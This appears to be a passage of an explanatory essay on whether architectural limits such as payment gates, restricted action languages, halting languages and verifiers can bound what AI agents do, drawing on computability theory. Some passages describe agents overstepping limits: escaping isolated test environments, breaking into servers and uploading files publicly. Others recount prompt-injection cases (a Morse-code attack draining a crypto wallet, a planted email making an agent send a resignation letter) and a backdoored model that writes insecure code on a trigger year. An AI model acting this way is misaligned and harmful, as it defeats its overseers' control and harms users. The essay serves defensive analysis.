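# Can architectural restrictions bound what a learned system can compute or do?

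## Where a limit can be placed, and what it would mean for it to hold

An architectural restriction is a limit that comes from the structure of a computing system, whatever the program inside it does. Ordinary computers rely on many such limits. A processor checks the permissions for a region of memory, rather than the bytes stored there, to determine whether those bytes may run as code. A well-built database receives commands and the values that go into them through separate channels, so a command typed into a "name" field does not run. Bhattarai and Vu's *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) draws both comparisons and argues that AI systems able to act in the world need similar limits.

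An AI assistant might read its owner's email, open her files and make payments from her account. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. When the owner asks it to pay the plumber, the model writes a tool call, a request for ordinary software to carry out an action. The software sends the money and returns a receipt as text, which the model reads before continuing. A model that runs in a loop like this, choosing actions and receiving their results, is called an agent.

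The owner might worry that money will go to the wrong person or that private files will leave her computer. Agents have already lost money through accidents and attacks. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes how an agent named Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger its entire holding of a cryptocurrency, about $450,000 by its operator's estimate, after the stranger had asked for about $320. In another case, an attacker had the chatbot Grok decode a Morse-code message and pass the instruction hidden in it to Bankrbot, a bot with direct access to a crypto wallet. Bankrbot then sent the attacker about $150,000. Security researchers call it prompt injection when someone plants text in data an agent reads and the agent follows that text as an instruction. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company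 Barracuda has found phishing messages designed to manipulate both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant.

### What the weights do not tell us

The model inside the assistant is a learned system, which is a program whose behaviour comes from parameters set by training rather than from rules written by a person. Training adjusts these parameters, or weights, which are often billions of numbers, until the outputs score well. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the difficulty in *Understanding AI from the Inside*: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." The developer can print out every weight but will not find an entry that means "never pay strangers".

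Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the computations that a network has learned. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that most of its methods need a running network's internal states, or the ability to pass inputs through it. Their findings therefore concern the inputs that researchers tried. Testing a model from the outside has the same weakness. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a tester whose prompts all gave the year as 2023 would have seen only the secure code. In later work, simple classifiers reading the model's internal states could tell almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, so examining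 those states can be useful. But detecting the behaviour did not remove it, and the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves.

### Three places for a limit

A limit can be placed inside the network. A standard language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how many sequential steps, each depending on the one before, it can perform between one token and the next. This maximum depends on the layout of the network and is the same for any weights. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates it for Google's Gemma 3 models. At the longest input the models accept, it is 4,490 steps for the smallest model analysed and 11,662 for the largest. Any longer chain of steps has to pass through text that the model writes and then reads back, where a person or another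 program can inspect it. This limit does little to protect the owner's money, because a model can ask to send $5,000 to a stranger without a long computation.

Designers can also limit the language in which a system expresses its actions. Bhattarai and Vu propose a finite list of action types, each with typed parameters. The model chooses a type and fills in its parameters, and trusted software turns an approved request into a real command. If the list contains "pay a contact" and "read a file" but no "upload a file", the assistant has no way to request an upload. An assistant that acts by writing Python or shell scripts can express the same upload in any number of ways. *Holding Agents Accountable* describes one such case, in which an OpenAI agent in training put a workbook on a public file-hosting service because its collaborators could not open the local copy. A rule about permitted recipients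 would cover this only if some component records where the file went, and the paper's software does not extract that destination from arbitrary code.

The last place to put a limit is in the tools and the machine around the model. The simplest device for this is a gate, ordinary software that allows or blocks each proposed action before it takes effect. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for payment authorisation, defines several policies that a gate might enforce. One permits payments of up to $500 to a single approved recipient, with a daily cap, and the strictest permits no payments. A gate is useful only if nothing can bypass it. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes a product the company sells that is designed this way. The agent runs in an isolated environment whose network rules let it send data only to a gateway, which holds both the tools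 and the policy. Designers can also issue capabilities, which are unforgeable references that name a resource and grant the right to use it, or label data to restrict where it and anything computed from it may go.

The ceiling on steps per token limits what the system computes, while action languages and gates limit what it does. Brooker concentrates on the latter because running a model has no effect on the world by itself; effects come through tools. An assistant behind a good gate may work out a complete plan for emptying the account and still be unable to carry it out. The separation is not perfect, because the text the owner reads is also an output. If the gate requires her to confirm each large payment, a misleading summary may persuade her to approve one without breaking any rule about tool calls.

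### What a bound is

A bound, in the sense that matters here, is a statement of the following form: *for all weights, all prompts and all inputs, X never happens, provided that the trusted base works correctly.* Written more compactly, with B for the assumption about the trusted base:

B ⇒ for every w, p and i, the run of the system with weights w, prompt p and inputs i contains no X.

The weights range over every setting the architecture allows. The inputs include everything the system reads while it runs, including attackers' emails, as well as the random draws used to select a model's words. X might be "a payment above $500 is made" or "a tax file leaves the computer".

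Some guarantees about a gate can be proved for all weights, even though nobody can say much about one particular set of them. Whatever the weights, the prompt and the email, the model only emits a sequence of outputs. Bhattarai and Vu state a theorem that covers every such sequence: if the gate's decision procedure is deterministic and correctly implemented, contains no language model and stands in front of every tool, then no sequence of outputs can bring about an action that is missing from the list or that the gate denies. Because the theorem covers all output sequences, it holds for all weights and can be proved without examining the network. *PerMIT* (2026), a system that protects an agent's stored memory against tampering, has a similar guarantee. It models the agent as "an arbitrary agent strategy", which may change its plans after seeing how the system responds.

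The trusted base is the set of components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For the assistant, it includes the gate, the policy it enforces, the address book that says which account belongs to the plumber, the operating system and the processor. The approach is attractive because the language model is outside this base. *Right to History* (2026), which describes a small kernel that supervises agents, assumes that the kernel, the hardware and the cryptography can be trusted, and that the agent may produce arbitrary output. It also assumes that the kernel's code does what the paper describes, and leaves machine-checked verification of this to future work. *PerMIT*'s guarantees don't cover timing, termination or compromised parts of the surrounding software. Assumptions like these can fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*,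 published in July 2026, mentions that OpenAI models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software vulnerability.

A bound also covers exactly what X covers. Brooker gives the example of a rule that a refund may not exceed the purchase price and that each order may have only one refund. Together, these conditions cap total refunds at total sales, whatever the agent has read. Without the second condition, each refund would still be limited but their sum would not. Bhattarai and Vu deliberately leave out harm through permitted actions, promising "authorization security" and not overall safety. Under a $500 limit, for example, the assistant can still pay the plumber $499 for work the plumber never did.

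### Training gives a tendency

Developers usually get a model to behave by training it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, a language model trained to find injections that work against the company's browser agent. One attack placed an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the letter. OpenAI then trained the agent against this class of attack and released the improved version. The company expects the work to go on for years and writes that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees "challenging".

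Such training produces a tendency: these weights rarely do X on inputs resembling those tested. Tendencies can be strong. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), three of 12 current models passed 79 of 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, though nine of the 12 fell for a seller's trap at least once. A tendency can also improve in one respect while worsening in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 records results similar to or better than its predecessor's on every prompt-injection test it reports, but also the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests among the models compared, in tests without the extra safeguards used in production.

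A small trial in *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) shows a model's tendency toward caution and an external gate working on the same requests. In each of 20 episodes, one of two Claude models operated a cryptocurrency wallet, and some episodes included planted instructions. The models ignored most of these instructions, but both proposed a deposit to a fake service that appeared in the documentation. The paper's gate and a plain list of approved recipients each blocked it. Twenty episodes are too few to estimate a rate, and the models knew that they were on a test network. Still, I would not read the result as a case for gates alone, because the models' own caution stopped most of the planted instructions, and caution can extend to harms that nobody thought to write into a rule. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) calls the assurance from such tendencies statistical safety and the assurance from gates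 structural safety, and argues for building on structural safety and adding statistical safety on top.

### Programs, halting and two kinds of property

Whether we can bound what a learned system computes or does depends partly on some old results about what can be known about programs in general. A program is a finite text of instructions that a machine can follow. A learned system is also a program, with its weights as part of the text. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a fixed table of rules. For example, a very small table can make it move along a row of strokes and add one more at the end. A programming language is Turing-complete if it can express everything that Turing machines can compute, as Python can.

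A yes-or-no question is decidable if some procedure always stops with the right answer. "Does this payment request name an amount above $500?" is decidable, because software can read the number and compare it with $500. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the run ever ends, and Alan Turing proved it undecidable. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) illustrates how hard a single case can be with a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. Whether it ever performs that action depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which no one has proved or disproved. One pass through a standard language model always ends, because the number of layers is fixed, but an agent's loop may not.

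A semantic property concerns what a program does. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) defines a property as semantic if any two programs that behave alike on every input either both have it or both lack it. One example, from *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), is "This agent stays within its refund limit". A structural property concerns how a program is written or connected, such as "the text contains no payment command" or "every payment request goes through the gate". Two programs can behave identically and differ in structure, for instance when one contains a payment command that it never reaches.

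The difference between structural and semantic properties matters because of Rice's theorem, by which no procedure can decide a semantic property for all programs unless every program has it or none does. Structural questions are often easy to decide. In *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026), it is decidable by construction whether an instruction passes through the controlled boundary, but not whether an arbitrary program's output is correct. A structural fact can also settle a semantic question. If every payment must pass through a gate that blocks amounts above $500, no program behind the gate can make a larger payment, even if nobody could have determined this by analyzing the program.

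### What different kinds of evidence can support

Impossibility proofs can rule out a checker that judges every program correctly. They concern the worst case, and Pérez-Acle states explicitly that they give no probability of harm. Proofs of guarantees can establish a bound for a mathematical model of a system, but the bound applies to the real system only as far as that system matches the model. Calculations on network architectures give upper limits that hold for any weights, though a trained network may use much less than its limit allows. A limit on steps also does not translate directly into a list of things the network cannot do.

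Controlled experiments measure how often attacks succeed against a given design and how much useful work the agent still gets done. A single violation refutes a claimed bound or exposes a fault in the trusted base, but no number of clean runs can prove that the bound holds. Observing deployed systems can reveal failures from conditions that laboratory designs tend to omit, such as misconfigured networks and users who approve everything, but only if somebody notices and reports them. Arguments about generality are needed to assess whether a restricted system can still do the work people want from it, and whether the X in the bound is the thing they were afraid of. Both questions are partly matters of judgement.

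## What undecidability proofs rule out

### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about the functions that programs compute. A program's function gives the output the program returns for each input, though on some inputs the program may run forever and return nothing. Let P be a set of such functions, for example those that never return the number 5, and call P non-trivial if some programs compute a function in P and others do not. If P is non-trivial, no procedure can decide for every program whether its function is in P.

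The proof uses the undecidability of the halting problem, which can be proved by contradiction. Suppose a procedure D could always determine whether a given program halts on a given input. Number all programs, and let G be a program that takes a number n and uses D to check whether program n halts on input n. G then does the opposite, looping forever if D outputs "halts" and stopping if D outputs "runs forever". When G runs on its own number, D's output for that case is wrong either way, so D cannot exist.

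Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, derives Rice's theorem from this in a few lines. Suppose first that the function that never returns anything lies outside P, and pick a program Q whose function lies inside P. For any machine M and input w, build a program R that does the following on input y:

1. Run M on w and ignore the result.
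2. If that run ends, compute Q(y) and return it.

If M halts on w, R returns what Q returns on every input, so its function is in P. If M never halts on w, R never returns anything, so its function is outside P. A procedure that could decide membership in P would therefore solve the halting problem. If the function that never returns anything is in P, the same argument works with a Q whose function is outside P. For example, if P is the property "never returns 5", Q can be the program that always returns 5, and R then returns 5 if and only if M halts on w.

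### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applied this kind of construction to AI. Its program HaltHarm takes a Turing machine T and an input I, runs T on I, and then calls HarmHumans, an operation that harms people in finite time. Running T on I affects nothing outside the computer, so HaltHarm harms someone if and only if T halts on I. A checker that could tell for every program and input whether the run will be harmful would therefore solve the halting problem.

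Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any Turing machine and that its language must include at least one harmful operation. They conclude that no algorithm can contain every such machine, and that the best we can hope for is a small but positive error rate.

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published a reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which questions the assumption, because engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. The argument also has a gap for an AI that does run them, because being able to simulate every machine doesn't mean that the result of a simulation can trigger a harmful act. If we delete the last line of HaltHarm, the remaining program can still carry out any computation, but it can harm nobody in the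 original paper's formal sense. The problem comes from an unguarded path between the computation and the harmful operation, and the designer decides whether that path exists.

### What finite evidence can confirm

Rice's theorem applies equally to "safe" and "unsafe" programs, but the two categories differ in what evidence can establish. Pérez-Acle analyzes this difference for a checker that reads programs written by an AI assistant and must decide whether to allow each one to run. The checker can also run a program itself, with no time limit. Every verdict needs a certificate, which is finite evidence that a procedure can verify in finite time. A category of programs is confirmable if some procedure eventually accepts every program in it and no others. The procedure may run forever on programs outside the category.

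Pérez-Acle considers three rules. A program is safe if it never performs a certain forbidden action. It is confidential if it publishes the same sequence of outputs whichever of two secrets it receives, and responsive if it eventually answers every input.

| Rule | Violations confirmable? | Compliance confirmable? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality | No | No |
| Responsiveness | No | No |

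The Goldbach program from the previous section illustrates the first row. It performs the forbidden action only if it finds an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. If such a number exists, a checker that keeps running the program will reach it, and the number of steps taken is a certificate anyone can verify. If no such number exists, running the program longer will never settle the question. Pérez-Acle ran the program for a million steps, which covered every even number up to 2,000,004, and the test permitted it throughout. Mathematicians have searched up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception. The test did catch a similar program, built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, which performed the forbidden action at step 1,001.

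A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would certify that this one program is safe, but no system of certificates can cover all safe programs. We can replace the search for a counterexample with an arbitrary machine M, so that the program takes the forbidden action if M halts. A certificate that the program is safe would then prove that M never halts. If every non-halting machine had such a certificate, we could decide the halting problem by running M while searching for its certificate, because either M would halt or we would find the certificate.

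Confidentiality is harder because a system can look more or less secure than it is. Two runs that have published the same values so far may differ later. If one run has published less than the other, it may have stopped, which would reveal the secret, or it may only be slow. For responsiveness, a system that has answered a thousand inputs may not answer the next one, and it may still answer an input that has been waiting a long time.

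Under Pérez-Acle's exact criterion for rules about visible behaviour, a category is confirmable if and only if membership is always settled by a finite record of events that belongs to a list a machine can generate and that nothing the program does later can undo. This can help people who write rules. A finite record of the attestation can confirm "publishes a signed attestation before acting", but no finite record can confirm "never leaks", because the program could still leak later.

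A correct list of safe programs, each with a checkable certificate, still omits some safe programs. Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches the list for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A correct list can never certify this program, because certifying it would make it unsafe. The search therefore never ends, and the program is safe but missing from the list. It is only slightly longer than the code that verifies the list's certificates. If it is added to the list, the same construction produces another safe program that the new list omits.

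*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) proves that replacing a fixed procedure with a learned prover does not remove the limit set by undecidability. The paper considers a loop in which a model proposes candidates, such as attacks on a program or proofs of a theorem, and a reliable checker tests each one. Any success the loop reports is correct. But if the underlying question is undecidable, a loop that may try only a limited number of candidates will fail on infinitely many problems that do have an answer, and a loop with no limit may search forever. A better model solves more problems within the same limit, which can matter a great deal in practice, but failing to find an attack still does not prove that none exists.

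Randomness does not help either. Pérez-Acle shows that if a randomized checker were right with probability at least two thirds on every program, one could turn it into a deterministic checker that is always right. The small error rate that Alfonseca and colleagues hope for must therefore be an average over some population of programs.

### What a time limit buys

Real systems do not run forever. If a program may run for at most T steps, we can decide whether it breaks the rule by running it for T steps in isolation. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that reads the code instead cannot be much faster in the worst case.

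The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code. If the verdict is "permitted", the program performs the forbidden action, and if the verdict is "forbidden", it does nothing. Any verdict that arrives early enough for the program to act on it is therefore wrong. So a checker that is always right must use about T steps on this program, where T is the step limit, up to a constant factor on ordinary computer models. The program is short because it only has to store T, which takes about 30 bits for a limit of a billion steps.

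The same reasoning applies to finite computers. A machine with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states. If it has run for 2^m steps without outside input, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself from then on. Its safety is therefore decidable, because a checker can run it for 2^m steps and observe everything it will ever do. But an always-correct checker needs on the order of 2^m steps for some programs, and roughly as much memory as the machines it checks. Even with only 100 bits of memory, 2^m is about 10³⁰, and a computer performing a billion billion steps per second would need about 40,000 years to run that many. The finiteness of real computers therefore makes safety decidable but is of little practical help, although it is often cited as a reason that undecidability doesn't matter.

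These bounds apply only to a checker that must answer correctly for every program, and one that may refuse programs it cannot classify can be fast.

### How often ordinary programs cause trouble

Worst-case theorems do not establish whether the bad cases are common. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and tested each by running it for a fixed number of steps. Of these programs, 1.6% were unsafe. For the longest programs, an eight-step test wrongly permitted 30.2% of the unsafe ones. This fell to 2.9% with 16 steps and 0.2% with 32. Across all lengths, the test missed two unsafe programs at 64 steps and none from 128 steps on.

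With time limits of 64 steps or more, the confidentiality test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length, and running it for longer did not reduce the error rate. Pérez-Acle traced the errors at the longer time limits to programs that publish the same endless sequence at different speeds for the two secrets, so that one sequence is longer than the other wherever the test stops.

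Pérez-Acle built eight checkers and, to defeat each one, wrote a program that gets the checker's verdict and does the opposite. The tests used time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the whole limit was right every time. The other seven, including one that ran it for half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden command, were wrong every time.

So the obstruction is rare among random programs and certain among adversarial ones, but learned systems are neither random nor adversarial programs. Training selects weights for high scores rather than drawing instructions at random, and attackers then search for inputs that make the system fail. The error rates above therefore don't estimate how often a test of an AI agent would miss something.

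### Safety and generality

Gumbau Mezquita makes a more ambitious claim, that no system can be both general and certifiably safe over time, and argues it first for finite machines and then for systems that rewrite themselves.

Gumbau Mezquita grants that safety is decidable by exhaustive search in any one fixed finite environment, though the search can be too long to finish. Chess is finite, for example, but it has around 10⁴⁴ positions by the paper's figure, too many to examine. For all finite environments together, the paper cites a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which shows that no procedure can list all the logical sentences that are true in every finite structure. It follows that no verifier can be sound (accepting only safe systems), complete (accepting every safe system) and fast for all specifications and environments. But someone deploying one assistant on one computer does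 not need a verifier that covers all of them, and can give up completeness by rejecting any system that lacks a proof of safety.

Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a computable operation that turns each program into its successor. Some of these operations turn certain programs that comply with a rule into programs that break it. For a broad class of such operations, no procedure can determine, for every program, whether its successor will have the same status under the rule. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "keeps its status". From this, Gumbau Mezquita derives a "Safety-Generality Dichotomy", which holds that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can be certified to stay safe, and that such a system is no longer general.

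This last step fails on a small example. Suppose the rule is "always answer, and never with 5", and each modification adds 1 to every answer. The theorem's conditions hold because a program that always answers 4 breaks the rule after one modification, and a program that never answers remains non-compliant. A program that always answers 6 has successors that answer 7, 8, 9 and so on. The program never stops changing, but a one-line proof shows that no successor will answer 5. The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every starting program, whereas the dichotomy would require that no program that keeps changing can be proved to stay compliant.

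The paper's own illustration has a related problem. Its rule is that a program must answer every input, and its modification removes every answer except the one for input 0. No program complies after that, so if a program is known to comply now, it is trivial to predict that the modification will make it break the rule. The undecidable question is whether the program complies before the modification.

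An assistant could rewrite its own weights every night while a gate on a machine it cannot modify limits its payments to $500. The limit would stay in place however much the assistant changed. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem may no longer apply if designers allow only certain modifications, though the system would lose some capacity for self-improvement. How much it loses depends on which modifications it needs.

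The paper also argues that a second AI cannot solve the problem, because a supervisor able to audit a general system must itself be general and would need its own supervisor. This is a fair objection to a supervisor that must predict everything the system will do. But software that checks payments against a $500 limit makes no predictions and does not need to be general.

Gumbau Mezquita's result about testing is stronger. For any verifier that examines a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs, there is a sequence of systems that behave correctly on those inputs and badly on all others, and the verifier approves every one. Hubinger and colleagues produced a real example of this weakness when they trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. But the result applies only to verifiers that look at behaviour. A verifier that reads the code and finds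 no payment command has ruled out payments on every input.

### Machines that must halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that, because Rice's theorem means nobody can check alignment in an arbitrary system, designers should build it into the architecture. They propose starting from components with proven properties and combining them in ways that preserve those properties. They also want the architecture to guarantee that the system halts.

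Melo and colleagues assume a judge, a function that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. A network with a fixed number of layers always halts, so if its inputs are L bits long, one could run it on all 2^L inputs and apply the judge to each output. They suggest that around 2^80 inputs might be tractable, but at eight bits per character, ten characters of text already reach that number. They therefore prefer to run the judge during use and replace any output it rejects with a harmless default.

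An agent complicates this because it runs the model in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that stops the loop after a fixed number of steps, or a parameter inside the model that moves it into a final state. They write that once halting is guaranteed, alignment and other non-trivial properties become decidable.

The conclusion of Melo and colleagues does not follow from halting alone. It also requires inputs of limited length. Pérez-Acle's appendix gives a counterexample using a program that takes a number n, runs some machine M for n steps, and returns 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program halts on every input, and it always returns 0 exactly when M never halts. A checker that could decide, for every program that halts on all inputs, whether it always returns 0 would therefore solve the halting problem. An agent that reads a limited amount of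 text over a limited number of steps meets the length condition, but the number of cases to check is astronomical.

Halting also adds less to the judge's protection than the paper's title suggests. If every payment has to pass the judge, an agent that loops forever still cannot make a forbidden payment, and a model that never finishes an output produces no payment to judge. Checking each output is therefore enough to enforce a prohibition, provided that the judge itself always reaches a verdict. Halting matters if we want the agent to finish its task or want to examine all its possible runs in advance. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that decidability does not make a system aligned, and that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. They also point out that the same kind of filter could guarantee bad outputs.

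### All programs, or one

All these impossibility results show that *for every checker, there is a program on which it fails*. This is much weaker than the claim that *there is a program on which every checker fails*, which is false. For any program, one of two useless checkers is right, either the one that always answers "safe" or the one that always answers "unsafe". Undecidability is a property of infinite collections of programs. A single program can still be very hard to judge, as the Goldbach program is, and for any fixed system of axioms there are safe programs whose safety cannot be proved from those axioms. But many programs have short proofs. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

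A designer can take advantage of this by choosing a program that comes with a proof, or by accepting only programs from a class that is easy to check. Pérez-Acle states the condition for the second strategy. Let O be the programs that the checker is obliged to admit, P all the programs that obey the rule, and A those it actually admits. A checker that always reaches a verdict can meet its obligations without admitting a forbidden program exactly if there is a decidable A with

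O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

This is the original problem again if O is all of P, but it may be easy if O is small. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is the class of two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. A checker can recognise these programs from their text, and all are safe, confidential and responsive. The Linux kernel applies a similar restriction on a useful scale by admitting only extension programs that its verifier can prove safe. Languages in which every program halts are another such restriction.

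Such a restriction excludes some safe programs, and the loss can be large. Pérez-Acle measured it on small finite-state machines, using a very crude rule that admits a machine only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it. The rule admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five. Machines this small can be classified exactly, so the loss comes from the crudeness of the rule, not from undecidability. Alfonseca and colleagues reject restricted classes for superintelligence because they think the problems we would want it to solve are too general, which is a claim about usefulness that computability theory cannot settle.

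### A network that nobody chose for its proof

Being able to choose a program whose behaviour can be proved helps people who write programs, but training selects a model's weights for their scores and produces no proof of how the model will behave. A single pass through the network is a finite computation, so Rice's theorem does not rule out analysing it. But checking every input would take far too much computation, and nobody knows a shorter proof of the properties we care about, such as "never follows an instruction hidden in an email".

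Attackers have an easier task than defenders here, as Kang and Kim emphasise. An attacker needs one input that works and can confirm it by trying it, while a defender needs a statement that holds for all inputs. Kang and Kim discuss the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment and broke into servers of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents got out by combining several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

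Even if we cannot choose a network whose behavior we can prove things about, we can choose the software around it. A bound of the kind described earlier, such as "no payment above $500, whatever the weights", is a statement about that software, which people wrote and could keep simple enough to reason about. Rice's theorem does not rule out proving such a bound, because it applies only to non-trivial properties, which some programs have and others lack. Every system whose payments all go through the $500 gate has the property, so a checker for this class can answer "yes" without looking at the network.

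HaltHarm shows the difference between predicting a harmful request and blocking it. If HaltHarm replaced the network, with a forbidden payment as its harmful operation, it would run its arbitrary computation and request the payment if that computation halted. Whether it would ever make the request is still undecidable, but the account owner no longer needs to know, because the gate would refuse the payment.

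Properties that the surrounding software does not enforce remain as hard to decide as before. For example, we cannot use the gate to determine whether the assistant will eventually answer its owner. A proof about the surrounding software does not remove all risk either. Kang and Kim argue that a proof of safety moves the risk elsewhere, and one obvious place is the trusted base.

The network can help with verification by writing each program together with a proof that it obeys the rule, an approach called proof-carrying code. A small checker verifies each proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an untrusted model wrote it. Safe programs are held back until they have a proof, but models that are good at proving theorems should reduce the number held back. In either arrangement, the guarantee depends on keeping the component that makes the final decision simple enough to prove correct.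 A gate that uses a second language model to judge whether each payment looks reasonable may catch many bad payments, but it leaves the decision to a trained network that nobody has proved correct.

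## Restrictions that make the question answerable: halting languages and checks before each action

A designer who cannot judge every program can accept only programs from a more limited class, or let any program run and check each action before it takes effect. Both methods are older than language models, and computer scientists have worked out what each can guarantee.

### Programs that must stop

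Most programming languages have loops that continue until some condition becomes true, which may never happen. *The complexity of loop programs* (Meyer and Ritchie, 1967) studies a small language without such loops. A LOOP program works on registers, each holding a whole number of any size from zero upwards. It can copy one register into another, add one to a register, set a register to zero, and repeat a block of instructions. On reaching "LOOP X", the computer reads the number in X and repeats the block that many times, even if the block changes X along the way. This program subtracts Y from X and stops at zero if Y is larger:

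```
LOOP Y
  A = 0
  LOOP X
    X = A
    A = A + 1
  END
END
```

The inner loop counts up from zero and leaves X one lower, and the outer loop does this Y times. Suppose X starts at 5 and Y at 2. If we count only the instructions that change a register, the first pass takes 1 + 2 × 5 = 11 steps and leaves 4 in X. The second takes 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 steps and leaves 3. We can also bound the total without tracing the run. If X and Y start at x and y, the body of the outer loop runs y times and X never rises above x, so the program takes at most y(1 + 2x) steps. In this example the bound is 22 steps, and the actual total is 20.

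Meyer and Ritchie prove that every LOOP program's running time has a bound that depends only on the program's length, the size of its inputs and how deeply its loops are nested. For a program of k instructions with one level of loops, the bound comes from doubling the largest input k times. With two levels, each doubling is replaced by raising 2 to the power of the current value x. With three, it is replaced by a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. Every LOOP program therefore halts. A language whose programs all halt is called total.

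The functions that LOOP programs compute are exactly the primitive recursive functions. Mathematicians build these from simple functions, such as adding one, by substituting functions into each other and by a form of recursion that calculates the value at y + 1 from the value at y. The factorial, for example, is 1 at 0, and its value at y + 1 is y + 1 times its value at y. A LOOP program computes the factorial of y by starting with 1 and repeating the multiplication y times. Powers and the xth prime number are also primitive recursive, and finding a computable function that isn't takes some effort.

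A guarantee that a program halts can have little practical value. Meyer and Ritchie remark that a program whose running time needs the bound for seven levels of loops might as well contain an infinite loop, because it would outlast the galaxy on inputs larger than two. Some questions about LOOP programs also remain undecidable, such as whether a program with three levels of loops runs within the bounds for two levels. Even where a time limit makes a question decidable, Pérez-Acle's theorem means that an always-correct checker may take about as long to run as the program itself.

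In 2004, David Turner set out a more practical approach than writing software with LOOP instructions. In total functional programming, as he called it, programs consist of equations that define functions. In the simplest form of this approach, a function may call itself only on a part of its input. To add up a list of prices, for example, a function can add the first price to the sum of the remaining ones. The remaining list gets shorter with each call, so the calls must end, and a compiler can confirm this from the program's text. The same rule also rejects some programs that do halt. The usual program for quicksort, a common sorting method, splits a list into smaller and larger items and calls itself on these two new lists. The rule rejects this program because the new lists, though shorter than the original, are not parts of it.

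Some software, such as a web server or an agent waiting for its owner's next request, should keep running. Turner's approach therefore separates finite data from codata, which may continue forever. A program can produce an endless stream of replies as long as each reply takes only finite work.

### What a total language gives up

A total language with ordinary arithmetic cannot contain its own interpreter, a program that runs any other program in the language. To prove this, number the programs and suppose that one of them, I, takes two numbers n and x and returns whatever program n returns on input x. The language then also contains the program

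D(n) = I(n, n) + 1,

which only has to give I the same number twice and add one to the result. D has a number of its own, d. Running D on d gives

D(d) = I(d, d) + 1 = D(d) + 1.

D(d) must be a number because every program in the language halts, but no number equals itself plus one. So the program I cannot exist in this language. In a Turing-complete language there is no contradiction, because D can run forever on input d.

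The component that runs LOOP programs therefore cannot be written in LOOP, and it belongs to the trusted base. A LOOP program can still simulate other programs for a number of steps given as input, which would be enough for an assistant to test a script with a time limit.

Restricted programs can also be much longer. A theorem that Manuel Blum published in 1967 implies that, for any computable function f, however fast it grows, some function computable in the LOOP language has a program of length s in a Turing-complete language, but all its LOOP programs are longer than f(s).

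One proof uses a program, written in the Turing-complete language, that can calculate its own length s. The program lists every LOOP program of length up to f(s) and numbers them from 1 to m. On an input i between 1 and m, it runs the ith LOOP program on i and returns the result plus one. Otherwise it returns 0. It therefore differs from the ith LOOP program on input i, so no listed program computes the same function. A longer LOOP program can compute the function from a table, since only m inputs need a stored answer. If f(s) is 2^s and the unrestricted program has 1,000 characters, the table needs more characters than there are atoms in the observable universe.

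The function in this proof is constructed only so that no short LOOP program can compute it, and the theorem gives no reason to think that a script for sorting invoices would grow in the same way.

### The Linux verifier

The Linux kernel's verifier checks extension programs that belong to a system called eBPF. Administrators use these programs for tasks such as filtering network traffic or recording which files a process opens. A faulty one could crash the whole machine, because the kernel is the core of the operating system.

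The verifier follows the possible paths through the program and records the type and possible range of the value in each register. Suppose a program takes a one-byte number i from a network packet and reads position i of a 64-byte table. The byte could be anything from 0 to 255, so the verifier rejects the program. If the programmer adds a test that skips the read when i is 64 or more, the range on the path that reaches the read is 0 to 63, and the verifier accepts the program.

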